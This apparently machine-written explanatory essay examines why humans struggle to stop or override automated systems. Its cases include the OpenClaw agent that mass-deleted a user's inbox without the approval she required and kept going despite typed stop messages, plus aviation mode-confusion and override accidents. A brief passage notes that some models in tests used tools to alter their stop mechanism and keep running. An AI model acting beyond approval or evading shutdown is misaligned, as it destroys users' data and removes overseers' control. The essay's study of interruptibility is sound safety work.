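# Reliable human override of AI agents when the means of intervention can fail

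## The steps between deciding to stop an agent and the agent stopping

Human override of an AI agent is any human action meant to replace, pause or end what the agent is doing. An agent is an AI model and the program that carries out the model's outputs through tools such as files, email accounts, networks or vehicles. Override matters because agents have side effects, which are changes outside their own computation, and some of these, such as a sent email or an emptied folder, are hard to undo. A person's decision to intervene takes effect through an intervention channel, which consists of the screen, the phone or keyboard, the network, the software that runs the agent, and the model itself. Every part of this channel can fail, and the fault may stay hidden until someone needs that part.

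Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, ran into such a failure in February 2026 while trying out OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on its owner's computer and takes orders through chat apps. Krebs on Security (2026) describes OpenClaw as most useful when it has complete access to the owner's digital life. Yue ran it on a Mac mini at home. She told it to check her inbox and suggest what it would archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to", according to her posts as reproduced in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*.

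The same routine had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Yue's real inbox was much bigger and filled the model's context window, the limited amount of text a model can consider at once. OpenClaw then ran a compaction, which replaces older parts of the conversation with a shorter summary. By Yue's account, the summary left out her instruction to ask first, and the agent began deleting emails in bulk. Windows Central reported that it deleted hundreds, while Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, wrote that it deleted the whole inbox.

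Yue was following this on her phone and typed orders into the chat, including "Do not do that" and "Stop don't do anything" (TechBriefly, 2026). The agent kept deleting. "I couldn't stop it from my phone," she wrote in a post that drew close to 10 million views, according to Fortune (2026). She ran to the Mac mini and shut down everything there. In a screenshot in IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*, she told the agent that it had not stopped "until I killed all the processes on the host". The agent apologized and said it had saved a new rule to memory, which was to show the plan, get approval, then execute. Like the lost instruction, that rule is text for the model to read.

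OpenClaw's source code suggests why the typed orders did nothing. Before *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases*, a code change that followed the incident, the program treated a message as a stop command only if the whole message was "/stop" or one of six words: stop, esc, abort, wait, exit and interrupt. A bare "stop" would have aborted the run, but "Stop don't do anything" matched nothing on the list, so the program would have treated it as ordinary conversation. The change added fourteen phrases, including that one, and made the program ignore trailing punctuation. "Do not do that" became a stop command only in a later change, which OpenClaw (2026) lists in its release notes of late February.

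This reconstruction is based on the code, not on logs from Yue's machine. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) also relies on her account and uses the word "reportedly". Yue said she had earlier deleted every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's files, but could not tell whether she had missed one.

### Seven steps

A stop works only if seven things happen in order.

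1. Someone notices the need. An agent that works overnight has no one watching it, and even an attentive owner can miss a slow drift in which each action looks sensible. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, a legal study of how institutions halt running systems, takes drift to be the common failure in realistic settings.
2. That person decides to intervene. Pilots on an unstable approach, for instance one that is too fast or too high, are supposed to break off the landing and go around. Perez cites a Flight Safety Foundation project which found that they do so in only about 3 percent of cases.
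3. The person issues the command. In February 2026 an escalator at a station in Somerville, Massachusetts, trapped a man by his shirt, and for more than twenty minutes riders went past him. Perez reports that two of them pulled at him briefly. Nobody pressed the marked stop button, and he died ten days later.
4. Something carries the command to the agent's program. A phone without a signal ends the attempt here. So does a queue: according to OpenClaw's *Steering queue*, a page of the program's documentation, an acknowledgment that a message went out does not mean that the running agent has taken it in.
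5. The program accepts the message as a command. Yue's sentences probably failed at this step. Acceptance can also come too easily, as with an agent in Perez's study that shut itself down and deleted its files for a stranger who had changed his display name to the owner's.
6. The command takes effect on work already under way. The stop phrases in OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run* abort the current task, but a background process that the agent has started needs a kill command of its own.
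7. The person gets confirmation. A friendly reply from the model is weak evidence. In OpenClaw a plain-language request to stop confirms nothing about whether the work has ended, whereas the explicit stop commands report the actual outcome.

Confirming whether the agent has stopped tells the person whether to try something else. Yue could watch her emails disappear, so she knew within moments that the messages from her phone had failed and that she had to run. Someone whose agent was changing records on a distant server could have typed the same words, read a polite answer and wrongly assumed the agent had stopped.

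### The model requests, the program executes

An agent runs in a loop. A program sends the model text containing the instructions, the conversation so far, and the results of earlier actions. The model returns more text, which may include a request for an action. A model asked to send an email, in Perez's words, "emits a request and nothing more." The program carries out the request with the passwords and permissions it holds, adds the result to the text, and calls the model again.

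A stop can therefore act on either part. Acting on the model means giving it an instruction and relying on it to request nothing further. The instruction must reach the model, still be in its context when it matters, and be followed. Yue's ask-first instruction was no longer in context when it mattered. The advantage of this method is that, when it works, the model can wind the job up sensibly, for example by finishing a half-written file or telling the other party to a negotiation that talks are off.

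Acting on the program means stopping it from executing requests, stopping it from calling the model, or removing the credentials it needs. This works whatever the model outputs, because the program is conventional software, but it is cruder. A program that stops halfway through moving a folder leaves some of the files in each place. The method also prevents only those effects that still have to pass through the program. Perez points out that a halted agent leaves behind scheduled tasks and instructions it has already sent.

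Both of Yue's safeguards, the instruction and the typed orders, depended on the model. Only the measure that acted on the program worked. A software gate that held back each deletion until she pressed a button would have survived the compaction, because it would not have relied on the model's memory. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in a report from an international AI safety meeting in Singapore whose contributors include Yue, advise developers to build shutdown and override mechanisms "outside the agent's reasoning loop". They also cite a Singapore government case study of OpenClaw, which recommends that kill switches run on a control layer that the agent cannot tamper with. This is expert advice, not an experimental result, but the email case fits it closely.

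### Kinds of intervention

"Stop" covers at least six different actions, and they leave different things running.

| Intervention | What it changes | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | The program holds the run where it is, ready to resume | Work the agent has already handed to other programs |
| Rejecting one action | The program refuses a single request | The run; the model may request the same result by another route |
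| Redirecting | New instructions reach the model in the middle of a run | The run, and any tool call already in progress |
| Cancelling a run | The program abandons the current task | Background processes and tasks scheduled for later |
| Ending a process | The operating system shuts the program down | Jobs on other machines; the program too, if something restarts it |
| Revoking access | An account or service refuses the agent's credentials | The agent's computation, and whatever it can reach by other means |

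Yue wanted to cancel a run, but the program most likely treated her words as an attempt to redirect it or as something to deal with later. OpenClaw's *Command queue* describes four settings for a message that arrives while the agent is busy. Under "steer", now the default, the message goes to the model at the next break between actions. If the agent is running its tool calls one after another, the program skips those it has not yet started; if it has launched a batch in parallel, the whole batch finishes first. Under "followup" and "collect", the message waits until the run is over, which is too late for someone trying to stop a mass deletion. Earlier versions used "collect" by default. Only "interrupt" aborts the run. The effect of a message therefore depends on a setting that the sender may have forgotten.

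OpenClaw cancels the waiting turns before the active one. If it ended the active run first, the next message in the queue could start a new run in a session that the user believed she had stopped. Closing the chat app cancels nothing, because a turn that the program has accepted can continue after the user's device disconnects. Revoked permissions still take effect in that situation, because the program checks them again before later actions.

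More drastic measures cause more disruption when they turn out to be unnecessary, which is one reason to have several options. Bengio and colleagues describe a "containment ladder" from IBM that starts with limits on how fast the agent may call its tools, then isolates sensitive resources, and ends with a kill switch that stops the agent permanently. None of these measures reverses what the agent has already done, such as deleting an email. Bengio and colleagues therefore count reversal as part of interruptibility, and assign it to whoever controls the environment in which the agent runs.

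### Steps in series

Suppose that step 1 works with probability p₁, step 2 with probability p₂, and so on, where "works" includes working in time. If the steps are independent, the chance that the whole stop succeeds is the product

P = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅ × p₆ × p₇.

If each of the seven steps works 99 percent of the time, P is 0.99⁷, or about 93 percent, so roughly one attempt in fifteen fails. For the whole chain to work 99 percent of the time, each step would have to work about 99.86 percent of the time.

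The chance of stopping an agent can't be higher than the chance that the least reliable step works. If Yue's typed sentences had a one in ten chance of counting as a command, she would have had at most a one in ten chance of stopping the agent, even with a perfect network and her full attention. Improving steps that already work well therefore barely raises the overall chance of success.

The product rule assumes that steps fail independently, but real failures tend to cluster. A dead network, for example, blocks both the command and the confirmation. For steps in series, the product rule still gives a figure close to the worst case. Suppose each of the seven steps fails exactly once in 100 emergencies. In the worst case, every failure occurs in a different emergency, so seven stops fail and 93 percent succeed. If all the failures occur in the same emergency, only one stop fails and 99 percent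 succeed.

A bigger worry is where the 99 percent comes from. The probabilities that matter are those at the moment somebody needs to stop the agent, but people usually measure them under ordinary conditions. Yue had weeks of good results from her test inbox, but she could learn little from them about her real inbox, which was large enough to trigger the compaction that removed her instruction. She later called relying on those results a "rookie mistake" and blamed overconfidence. The mistake is easy to make because the conditions that cause an agent to go wrong can also weaken the means of stopping it.

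Errors also compound in the agent's own work. Shyamal Anadkat, a former applied AI engineer at OpenAI, told Goldman that a system with 95 percent accuracy on individual steps "becomes chaotic over a 20-step autonomous workflow." If errors at each step are independent, the chance of twenty correct steps in a row is 0.95²⁰, about 36 percent. Longer tasks are therefore more likely to require stopping the agent, and they are also the tasks people most want to leave unattended.

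### What aviation and driving already know

Pilots and drivers have faced a version of this problem for decades. They supervise an autopilot or a lane-keeping system that does the routine work, and on rare occasions they have to take over within seconds. Perez notes that vigilance decays when someone monitors a process that rarely requires action, which applies to a long flight and to an evening with an email agent. Crashes leave wreckage and recorded data, and public investigators publish their findings, so there is much better documentation of how people notice, decide and act under these conditions in cockpits and cars than with software agents.

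That record applies best to the human steps in the chain and less well to the sixth step, because an aircraft does not reason about its own off switch. Flight software can overrule a pilot, but only in ways that its engineers built in. In Perez's comparison, a train resists stopping only through momentum. An agent may have a description of its stop mechanism in its context, along with tools that can alter it, and in controlled tests some models have used such tools to keep running. Nothing in Yue's account suggests that her agent did this, and a list of six words is enough to explain why it kept deleting.

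## Mode confusion: acting on a false belief about what the system is doing

Someone who wants to stop or redirect a machine has to know what her command will do. That often depends on the machine's mode, which determines what a given input does. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, describe an airliner on which pilots enter either a vertical speed or a descent angle through the same display, where 2,500 feet per minute looks almost the same as 2.5 degrees. At a landing speed of 140 knots, a 2.5-degree descent loses about 600 feet per minute, so a pilot who intends that angle but enters it in vertical speed mode descends about four times too fast.

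An operator makes a *mode error* by doing what would be right in one mode while the machine is in another. *Mode confusion* is the false belief behind the error, about either which mode the machine is in or what that mode will do. An *automation surprise* occurs when the machine does something the operator did not expect. *An Automated Method To Detect Potential Mode Confusions* (Rushby, Crow and Palmer, 1999) treats mode confusion as one type of automation surprise, but either can occur without the other. A pilot can hold a false belief for an hour before anything exposes it, and an undetected sensor failure can surprise a pilot who understands the modes perfectly.

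Early research on mode errors dealt with devices such as word processors, where nothing goes wrong until the user types something. But an autopilot changes the aircraft's path, and sometimes its own mode, without anyone touching it. An operator who wrongly believes the machine is already doing what she wants can therefore cause harm by doing nothing. In many cars, for example, lane centering can switch off at faded road markings while the cruise control keeps holding the speed, so nobody is steering if the driver doesn't notice the change.

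### Not knowing and not noticing

Sarter and Woods trace mode confusion to two causes. An operator may misunderstand how the machine works (a faulty mental model), or the display may make the machine's current state hard to see. They tested for both by having twenty airline pilots each fly a one-hour trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a Boeing 737-300 simulator. Fourteen had flown the type on scheduled routes, and six were about to finish their training on it. An instructor played the other pilot and the air traffic controller, while an observer took notes and introduced failures. At quiet moments the researchers asked the pilots what the automation would do next, or how to make it do something else.

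Fewer than six of the 20 pilots had trouble with routine tasks such as changing the route. Abandoning a takeoff was much harder. The researchers asked each pilot how to do this at 40 knots with the autothrottle on. Below 64 knots, the autothrottle drives the thrust levers to takeoff power, so if a pilot pulls them back without disconnecting the autothrottle, they move forward again. Sixteen pilots described pulling back the levers, reversing thrust and braking, but did not mention the autothrottle. Thirteen of them did not understand how it controls thrust during takeoff. The other three understood but failed to apply what they knew, which Sarter and Woods call inert knowledge. Of the four who gave the right answer, one knew it only as standard procedure.

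The pilots also had trouble taking back control near the ground. If a controller tells a crew on an automatic approach to turn away from traffic, the crew first has to leave the approach mode. Only three pilots could name all three ways to do this, and seven could name none. Six wrongly thought that pressing the approach button again would switch the mode off.

Those pilots lacked knowledge, while others failed to notice a change. At about 3,000 feet, the researchers cut the radio signal that guides the aircraft down to the runway, and its symbols disappeared from the main display. Some pilots took several minutes to realize this, although they were looking directly at the display. Sarter and Woods conclude that the absence of a symbol may be a poor way to signal a fault.

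The study was small, its participants were volunteers, and the takeoff result comes from what pilots said they would do. In a real cockpit they might feel the levers creep forward and hold them back, as two of them argued. But the study made every pilot face situations that rarely come up on ordinary flights, so it could find gaps that years of flying had not exposed.

Later evidence suggests that pilots miss many mode changes even when the display highlights them. Rosenkrans (2008), in *Autoflight Audit*, quotes a 2004 report by Boeing researchers on airliners with about 25 autoflight modes. The pilot's main display briefly shows a green box around each new mode, but Boeing found that pilots miss 30 to 40 percent of these changes. Rosenkrans also describes a 1995 simulator experiment in which researchers triggered vertical mode changes that the pilots had not commanded. Although the display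 announced each change normally, 11 of the 12 pilots deviated significantly from the intended path.

Missing a mode change does not always matter, because the crew expects many of them. The dangerous changes are those nobody ordered. In December 2007, a Boeing 737 flew through another aircraft's wake, and its autopilot dropped out of the mode that was turning it to an assigned heading, which neither pilot noticed. According to the captain's report, also in Rosenkrans, they were about 70 degrees off course when a controller corrected them.

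### Asiana flight 214

On July 6, 2013, an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 struck a seawall short of the runway at San Francisco, and three of its 291 passengers died. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214*, the aircraft was too high as it neared the airport, and the pilot flying chose a mode called flight level change to bring it down faster. In that mode, the automation flies the aircraft to the altitude the crew has selected. Less than a minute earlier, he had selected 3,000 feet, the height to climb to if they had to abandon the landing. The aircraft was below that, so it began to climb.

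He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers to idle. This overrode the climb, but it also put the autothrottle into HOLD mode, in which it does not control airspeed. None of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed the change. At 500 feet the airspeed was correct, at 137 knots, but the aircraft was still slowing. The levers were still at idle, and the aircraft was descending at about 1,200 feet a minute when it needed about 700. The crew became aware of the problem at about 200 feet but did not begin to go around until they were below 100 feet, when the aircraft could no longer climb away in time.

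The pilot flying was a captain in training on the 777. Rosenkrans (2015), in *Lasting Impact*, reports his false beliefs from a talk by two NTSB investigators. The pilot thought that the autothrottle would resume controlling speed after his manual override, and that it would activate by itself if the aircraft became too slow. The 777 does have such a "wake-up" feature, but it does not work in HOLD mode. A 10-second annunciation of the mode had appeared on the display while the instructor, who was monitoring the flight, was busy with the flaps. Even if the trainee had read it, he might still have expected the autothrottle to protect him.

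Robert Sumwalt, an NTSB board member, said that a Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) test pilot had also failed to understand this feature on the Boeing 787, FlightGlobal reported. Asked whether crews knew about it, the head of training at a large 777 operator said, "I don't think it was widely known at all." The NTSB listed Boeing's inadequate documentation and Asiana's inadequate training among the contributing factors.

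The crew could have restored speed control by turning off both flight directors, the guidance cues on each pilot's display. According to AIN's *Asiana 214*, having both off at the same time would have reset the autothrottle, but at least one was always on. In its *Safety Recommendation* (2014), the NTSB asked the airline for guidance that pilots should turn off both flight directors when they disconnect the autopilot on a visual approach and are not following the flight directors' cues.

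### Overtrust and misunderstanding

The instructor took about 17 seconds to detect the low airspeed, and the pilot flying took at least 24. William Bramble, one of the two investigators, attributed these delays largely to overreliance on automation. The crew believed the autothrottle was controlling the speed, so they looked elsewhere.

*Models of Automation Surprise* (2017) tested this kind of explanation against a rival one in a survey of 200 Dutch airline pilots. In the first model, by Parasuraman and Manzey, people trust automation too much and stop checking it. If so, a surprise should reduce their trust, and a warning system or a colleague should often reveal the problem. In the second model, by Rankin, Woltjer and Field, people fit what they see into their current understanding until the mismatch becomes too large. If so, they should often discover the problem themselves, and the main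 cause should be a poor understanding of what the automation does in that situation.

Of the 180 pilots who described a surprise, 59 percent said their trust had not changed, and only 9 percent rated their loss of trust in the upper half of the scale. Of those who said how they discovered the surprise, 89 percent had noticed it themselves. The paper concludes that the second model fits better.

Its evidence on causes is weaker. In 63 percent of the surprises, the pilots blamed a system malfunction, which the paper interprets as a sign that they had misunderstood a working system. That may be right, given how reliable these systems are, but it is an interpretation. Pilots blamed complacency or too much trust 38 times, which is 12 percent of the 315 causes they named, the figure the paper gives, but 21 percent of the 180 surprises. People are also reluctant to call themselves complacent, and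 they cannot report misunderstandings they never noticed.

The two explanations are hard to separate for flight 214. The pilot trusted the autothrottle because he misunderstood it, and advice to be less trusting in general would not have helped him identify which of its functions to doubt.

The survey also found that the average pilot has about three automation surprises a year, and that 90 percent of these surprises do not put the aircraft into an undesired state. Pilots usually have time to recover. But Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, explain that crews generally discover their mistake from what the aircraft does, such as flying through the altitude where it should have leveled off, and not from the displays. By then they may have too little time to recover. Similarly, the operator of a software agent may discover that it was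 still running only by seeing the files it has changed.

### Running the machine and the belief side by side

Experiments with pilots can cover only a small fraction of the situations that might confuse them. *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises* (Rushby, 2002) describes a way to search all of them, at least in a simplified model. Rushby represents the machine as a state diagram, which shows its possible states and the inputs that move it from one to another. He represents the operator's belief as a second diagram and feeds both the same inputs.

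More formally, let s₀ be the machine's starting state and δ(s₀, w) the state it reaches after a sequence of inputs w. Let t₀ and ε(t₀, w) be the same for the belief. The two diagrams need not have the same states, because a useful mental model leaves out detail. What matters is whether they agree on some question that the operator cares about, such as "will the aircraft level off?" If f gives the machine's true answer and g the operator's answer, mode confusion is possible whenever there is a sequence w with

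f(δ(s₀, w)) ≠ g(ε(t₀, w)).

The inputs include events that nobody commands, such as nearing a selected altitude. If the number of states is finite, a program called a model checker can try every reachable combination and print the sequence that leads to a disagreement.

Rushby's example comes from a NASA simulator study. A crew in a simulated MD-88 had clearance to climb to 5,000 feet. The captain selected that altitude, which armed the autopilot to level off there. Shortly after 4,000 feet, the autopilot automatically switched to capture mode, which flies the level-off, and disarmed the original setting. A tenth of a second later, the captain adjusted the climb rate. This took the autopilot out of capture mode, so it was no longer set to level off. "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm," the captain said, and the aircraft leveled off at about 5,500 feet after he intervened.

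Rushby assumed a pilot who believes that an armed setting stays armed until the aircraft reaches the altitude or the pilot disarms it. The model checker found the captain's problem in 0.24 seconds:

| Event | Autopilot's mode | Level-off armed | Will it level off? | Does the pilot think so? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Vertical speed | No | No | No |
| Pilot arms the level-off | Vertical speed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
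| Aircraft nears the altitude | Capture | No | Yes | Yes |
| Pilot selects vertical speed | Vertical speed | No | No | Yes |

In the third row, the machine has already changed in a way the pilot's model does not include, but the machine and the model still give the same answer. They differ only once the pilot makes the next input, which would have been harmless a moment earlier.

Leveson and Palmer had analyzed the same case by hand and proposed a repair. When Rushby added it to his model, the search found a new mismatch, in which a pilot who selected altitude hold would unknowingly disarm the level-off. He undid that part of the repair, and the search then found a problem with pressing the arming button twice. After one more change, the two diagrams matched in all seven reachable states.

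Asaf Degani and Michael Heymann, whose work Rushby cites, described an autopilot in service whose pilots could not accurately predict the effect of some of their actions. This can happen when two internal states look the same on the display but respond differently to the same button. Paying closer attention does not help the operator then, because the display does not show the information she needs.

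The method depends on its diagrams. Rushby did not know whether his model matched the real autopilot, and he chose a plausible belief for the pilot rather than measuring one. A clean result means only that the modeled design holds no surprises for someone with that belief. The method also gives no probabilities and does not cover an operator who is too busy to think.

### A Stop button with two meanings

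The same analysis applies to a coding agent. The agent in the code editor Cursor can pause before it runs a terminal command and wait for the user to approve or skip it. In *Stopping the agent when it is paused at a terminal command*, a thread on Cursor's support forum, a user complained that pressing Stop during such a pause no longer stopped the agent, which went on to make more tool calls and change more files. The user's version dated from December 19, 2025, and a follow-up post said that the problem had lasted more than a month.

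The user's belief can be drawn as a diagram with three states: working, waiting for approval, and ended. When the agent proposes a command, the run goes from working to waiting. Approve and Skip both return it to working, and Stop ends it from either state. Judging from the report, the program's diagram differs only in that pressing Stop while the run is waiting returns it to working, as Skip does. The shortest sequence that exposes the difference is a proposed command followed by Stop, after which the program is working but the user believes the run has ended.

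Pressing Stop again should end the run if the agent is still working, although the user had not tested the button outside these pauses. If the agent has already proposed another command, the second press also rejects only that command. The user reported sometimes having to click several times, after which the agent continued anyway.

Rejecting one step can also make matters worse. The model doesn't get that step's output, and the user found that its next steps were then often wrong. People tend to press Stop because the agent is already doing something they don't want, so this is a bad time for it to continue with less information.

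Stop acted as "reject this step", but probably not by design, since Cursor's staff called this a known issue and said they were working on a fix. The evidence is also one user's report, and the user described the behavior as inconsistent. Still, the user had good reason to believe that Stop would end the run. By this account, Cursor had removed a separate button for rejecting a command and suggesting something else, and told users that Stop did the same job. Stop did end the run at that time, but a later version changed the behavior and made the user's belief false. A coding agent may change overnight in this way, without the training that pilots get before they move to a new type of aircraft.

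State diagrams suit the program around a model because that program has relatively few states. They are much less useful for instructions that exist only as text, like the ask-first rule that OpenClaw's compaction removed, because a small diagram can't predict what a model will do with the text in its context.

### Displays, training and fewer modes

Clearer displays help operators avoid mode confusion. Rushby tested one by adding two things to the model: a light that shows whether the level-off is armed, and a forgetful pilot whose belief about it can flip at any moment. No action led to a surprise, but only if the pilot read the light before every action and the model kept the earlier fix to the arming button.

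In practice, operators often don't look at the display, as Boeing's figure shows. FAA guidance that accompanied its 2006 rules suggests boxing or flashing a newly engaged mode briefly, for example for 10 seconds. The annunciation on flight 214 lasted that long. Mode confusion also makes a display less useful, because operators who believe they know what the system is doing see no reason to check it.

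The evidence on training is mixed. In Sarter and Woods's study, five of the six pilots still in training forgot at least once to switch on a mode after entering new targets, but only two of the 14 experienced pilots did. In *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, by Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe, neither flight experience nor the source of a pilot's training explained why some pilots understood the autopilot better than others. They asked 202 airline pilots why a properly working autopilot had done something unexpected, and could use the answers of 178. For the simplest of five scenarios, 83 percent gave explanations that were all acceptable. The figure fell to 49 percent for an autopilot that failed to level off after a change of altitude, which is similar to Rushby's example, and to 21 percent for a programmed descent that missed its altitude limits.

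Mauro and colleagues conclude that current training is not good enough and want pilots to learn what each mode controls, what data it uses, what target it pursues, and what happens when it reaches or misses that target. The Asiana pilot would probably have benefited from such training. Yet one ground instructor said he had warned a group of students, including this pilot, about the exceptions to the autothrottle's wake-up feature. The warning did not help the pilot on the approach, perhaps for the same reason that three of Sarter and Woods's pilots forgot to disconnect the autothrottle even though they could explain it.

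Sarter and Woods recommend designing systems with fewer and simpler modes, and by 2008 Boeing had presented a concept with seven modes instead of the usual 25 or so. Mauro and colleagues doubt that designers can simplify the automation much, because it has to deal with complex airspace. This objection is fair for an autopilot, which needs several ways to change altitude, but weak for a stop button. Cursor could make Stop end the run in every state and put rejection on a separate button, as it once did. Users could then stop the agent even if they didn't realize it was waiting for approval.

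## Override authority when human and automation command different things

An operator who knows which mode a machine is in may still find that her command does nothing because the automation is commanding something else. *Override authority* determines whose command takes effect. To define it, a designer has to specify which command takes priority, under what conditions and for how long, and how the operator learns that the automation has overridden hers.

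Let u be the human's command, a the automation's command, and c what reaches the machine. Four rules are common:

| Rule | What reaches the machine | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnect | c = u once the human's input passes a threshold, and the automation switches off | An autopilot that drops out when the pilot pushes hard on the control column |
| Add | c = u + a | The pilot moves one control surface while the autopilot moves another |
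| Limit | c = u, but never beyond a bound b that the automation calculates | Protection against stalling |
| Separate control | c = a, whatever u is, until the human operates a different control | A cutout switch |

Each rule has a weakness. Under the first rule, an accidental bump can switch the automation off. Adding the two commands together can hide a conflict while they cancel out. A limit is unreliable if the calculation behind it is wrong, and a separate control helps only if the person knows about it and can reach it.

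Operators may also fail to notice that they have been overruled. Pizziol, Tessier and Dehais (2014), in *Petri net-based modelling of human–automation conflicts in aviation*, designed an autopilot with features from several real ones, searched a formal model of it, and found three changes that a pilot might miss. For instance, if the aircraft came within 5 knots of its maximum speed in level flight, the autopilot started a climb by itself, and the main sign was a red number on the display. Ten general aviation pilots then met all three conflicts in a simulator. Eight didn't notice the first, which led to a potential collision with another aircraft. All ten noticed the other two, but three handled the second incorrectly, and only one said he had understood what the autopilot was doing in the third. Because this autopilot was known to produce such conflicts, the experiment doesn't show how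 often they occur in service.

### China Airlines flight 140

On April 26, 1994, the first officer of a China Airlines Airbus A300-600R was flying the approach to Nagoya, Japan, by hand in good weather. At about 1,070 feet he accidentally triggered the go lever, according to the *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (1996) of Japan's Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission. This lever starts a go-around, in which the aircraft abandons the landing and climbs away. It sits just below the thrust lever's knob and moves in the same direction as the thrust lever does when a pilot pulls it back.

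The captain noticed and said "disengage it". The first officer pushed the control column forward to descend back to the approach path. Thirteen seconds after the slip, one of them engaged both autopilots, perhaps hoping they would return the aircraft to that path. Go-around mode was still active, so the autopilots commanded a climb.

The pilot and the autopilots were working against each other through two surfaces on the tail. Pushing the column overpowered the autopilots at the elevators, the hinged flaps at the back of the tailplane. But it had no effect on the horizontal stabilizer, the tailplane itself, and the autopilots kept adjusting its angle. In about 18 seconds they moved it from 5.3 to 12.3 degrees nose-up, close to its limit. The stabilizer, including the elevators, has about three times the area of the elevators alone. At first the opposing inputs roughly cancelled out, so the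 aircraft flew level and then descended.

The first officer apparently tried the trim switch three times. The switch normally moves the stabilizer but does nothing while an autopilot is engaged. The captain told him twice that they were in go-around mode, but neither pilot managed to get out of that mode. They had probably pressed only the landing mode button, but the system required them to select a different vertical mode and a different lateral mode first.

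After 31 seconds the first officer disconnected the autopilots. He now had full authority, but the stabilizer stayed where the autopilots had left it. "Sir, I still cannot push it down," he said. A function meant to prevent stalls then increased thrust, which raised the nose further. The captain took over and pushed the column fully forward, then gave up on the landing and applied full thrust. The nose rose to more than 52 degrees, and the aircraft stalled and crashed 100 seconds after the first officer had touched the go lever. Of the 271 people on board, 264 died.

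The captain had told the first officer to push, so he evidently expected pushing to work, but the Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission could not establish why. He may not have known that the autopilots were on, or his experience with the Boeing 747 may have led him to think he could overpower them. The A300's design encouraged this belief, because it let pilots help the autopilot with the column while it was capturing the approach path. The aircraft's manual described overriding as a protection against a malfunctioning autopilot but prohibited it when the autopilot was working normally, and gave no criterion for telling the two apart.

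Nothing actively alerted the crew to the moving stabilizer. In the original design, a sound played when the stabilizer moved, in both manual and automatic flight. British regulators asked Airbus to reduce excessive use of the sound during automatic landings, and Airbus removed it altogether when the autopilot was in command. The only remaining cues were two indicators and a pair of turning wheels beside the pilots' seats, and the cockpit was dark.

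There had been three similar incidents, in 1985, 1989 and 1991. After the first, Airbus developed a modification that disconnected the autopilot when a pilot applied 15 kilograms of force to the column, except in go-around mode or in the last 400 feet of an automatic landing. According to the aviation journalist Learmount, European certifiers required the go-around exception because they saw an automatic go-around as an emergency measure for landings in almost no visibility. They did not want pilots to interfere with it except by deliberately disconnecting the autopilot. They dropped this requirement in March 1996 because of the accident.

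Airbus had already offered a further modification in June 1993 that let pilots disconnect the autopilot in go-around mode above 400 feet by applying force to the control column. Airbus classed the change as "recommended", and China Airlines planned to install it when the flight computers next needed repair. The commission concluded that the modification would have kept the aircraft out of this situation.

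### Qantas flight 72

On the A330, the pilot's sidestick sends commands to computers, which move the control surfaces and limit what the pilot can do. The wing stalls if its angle of attack (the angle at which it meets the air) gets too high, so the computers lower the nose before that happens. On October 7, 2008, they lowered the nose of a Qantas A330 that was cruising normally at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth.

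The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight upset* (2011) traces the event to brief false values, or spikes, from one of three units that supply flight data. The autopilot disconnected two seconds after the spikes began, and the captain flew by hand amid repeated warnings, most of them false. Two minutes after the first spikes, the nose suddenly dropped. He immediately pulled back on the sidestick, but for about 1.8 seconds his input had no effect. The aircraft then responded normally. It had fallen 690 feet by the time he recovered, and people without seat belts had hit the ceiling. A second, milder drop followed less than three minutes after the first, and the sidestick had no effect for about 2.8 seconds. At least 119 of the 315 people on board were injured, 12 of them seriously.

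The computers had three measurements of the angle of attack and used the average of the first two. If either of these strayed too far from the middle value of the three, the computers held the last good average for 1.2 seconds. They then accepted the next pair of values without comparing them to the third. This worked unless a second spike was present at that moment. Simulations reproduced the first drop with a false value of 50.6 degrees from the faulty unit and a true value of 2.3 degrees from a good one. Their average is about 26 degrees, far above the stall threshold. Two protective functions then commanded 4 and 6 degrees of nose-down elevator, which the computers added for a total of 10 degrees.

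The limit rule in the table had become a harsher one. Suppose u is how far up the pilot wants the nose to go and b is the most the computers allow. Normally b is well above u, and the pilot doesn't notice the limit. A false reading can push b so low that the output is b for every possible u. The pilot then has no authority, although the designers intended only to trim the extremes of his commands.

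The crew had no way of knowing this. Before the first drop, none of the caution messages pointed to a problem with the flight controls. Afterwards, the crew thought the system had reverted to direct law, its most basic level, because automatic trimming had stopped. It had actually reverted to an intermediate level, in which one of the two protective functions was switched off. The ATSB points out that this reversion also limited the danger, because the computers' internal checks would be expected to switch off that function after two such events. The protections were also restricted near the ground, so the bureau considered it very unlikely that this flaw could have destroyed the aircraft.

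### The Boeing 737 MAX

*Wrong, Strong, and Silent* (Dekker and Woods, 2024) uses two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people, as its main example of automation that a crew could not control. Boeing had added a function called MCAS, which turned the stabilizer nose-down when a single sensor indicated that the angle of attack was too high. MCAS stopped after 10 seconds but could start again 5 seconds later for as long as the sensor reading stayed high.

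On October 29, 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS soon after Lion Air flight 610 left Jakarta. The pilots pulled back on the column. On earlier 737s, pulling against a moving stabilizer stopped the electric trim motor, but MCAS bypassed this cutoff. MCAS was meant to lower the nose when a pilot might well be pulling, so the cutoff would have defeated it. The column still moved the elevators, but MCAS moved the larger stabilizer against them, as the autopilots had at Nagoya.

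The pilots also had thumb switches for the electric trim, which did interrupt MCAS. The captain used them more than twenty times to bring the nose back up, but each time he gained only a few seconds before MCAS could start again. He then handed control to the first officer, whose trim inputs were too short to undo what MCAS had done, and the aircraft dived into the sea. Dekker and Woods write that neither the manuals nor the training had named MCAS, and that it moved the stabilizer faster than pilots could counter with the switches. The captain countered it repeatedly, however, which suggests that its repeated activation was at least as dangerous as its speed.

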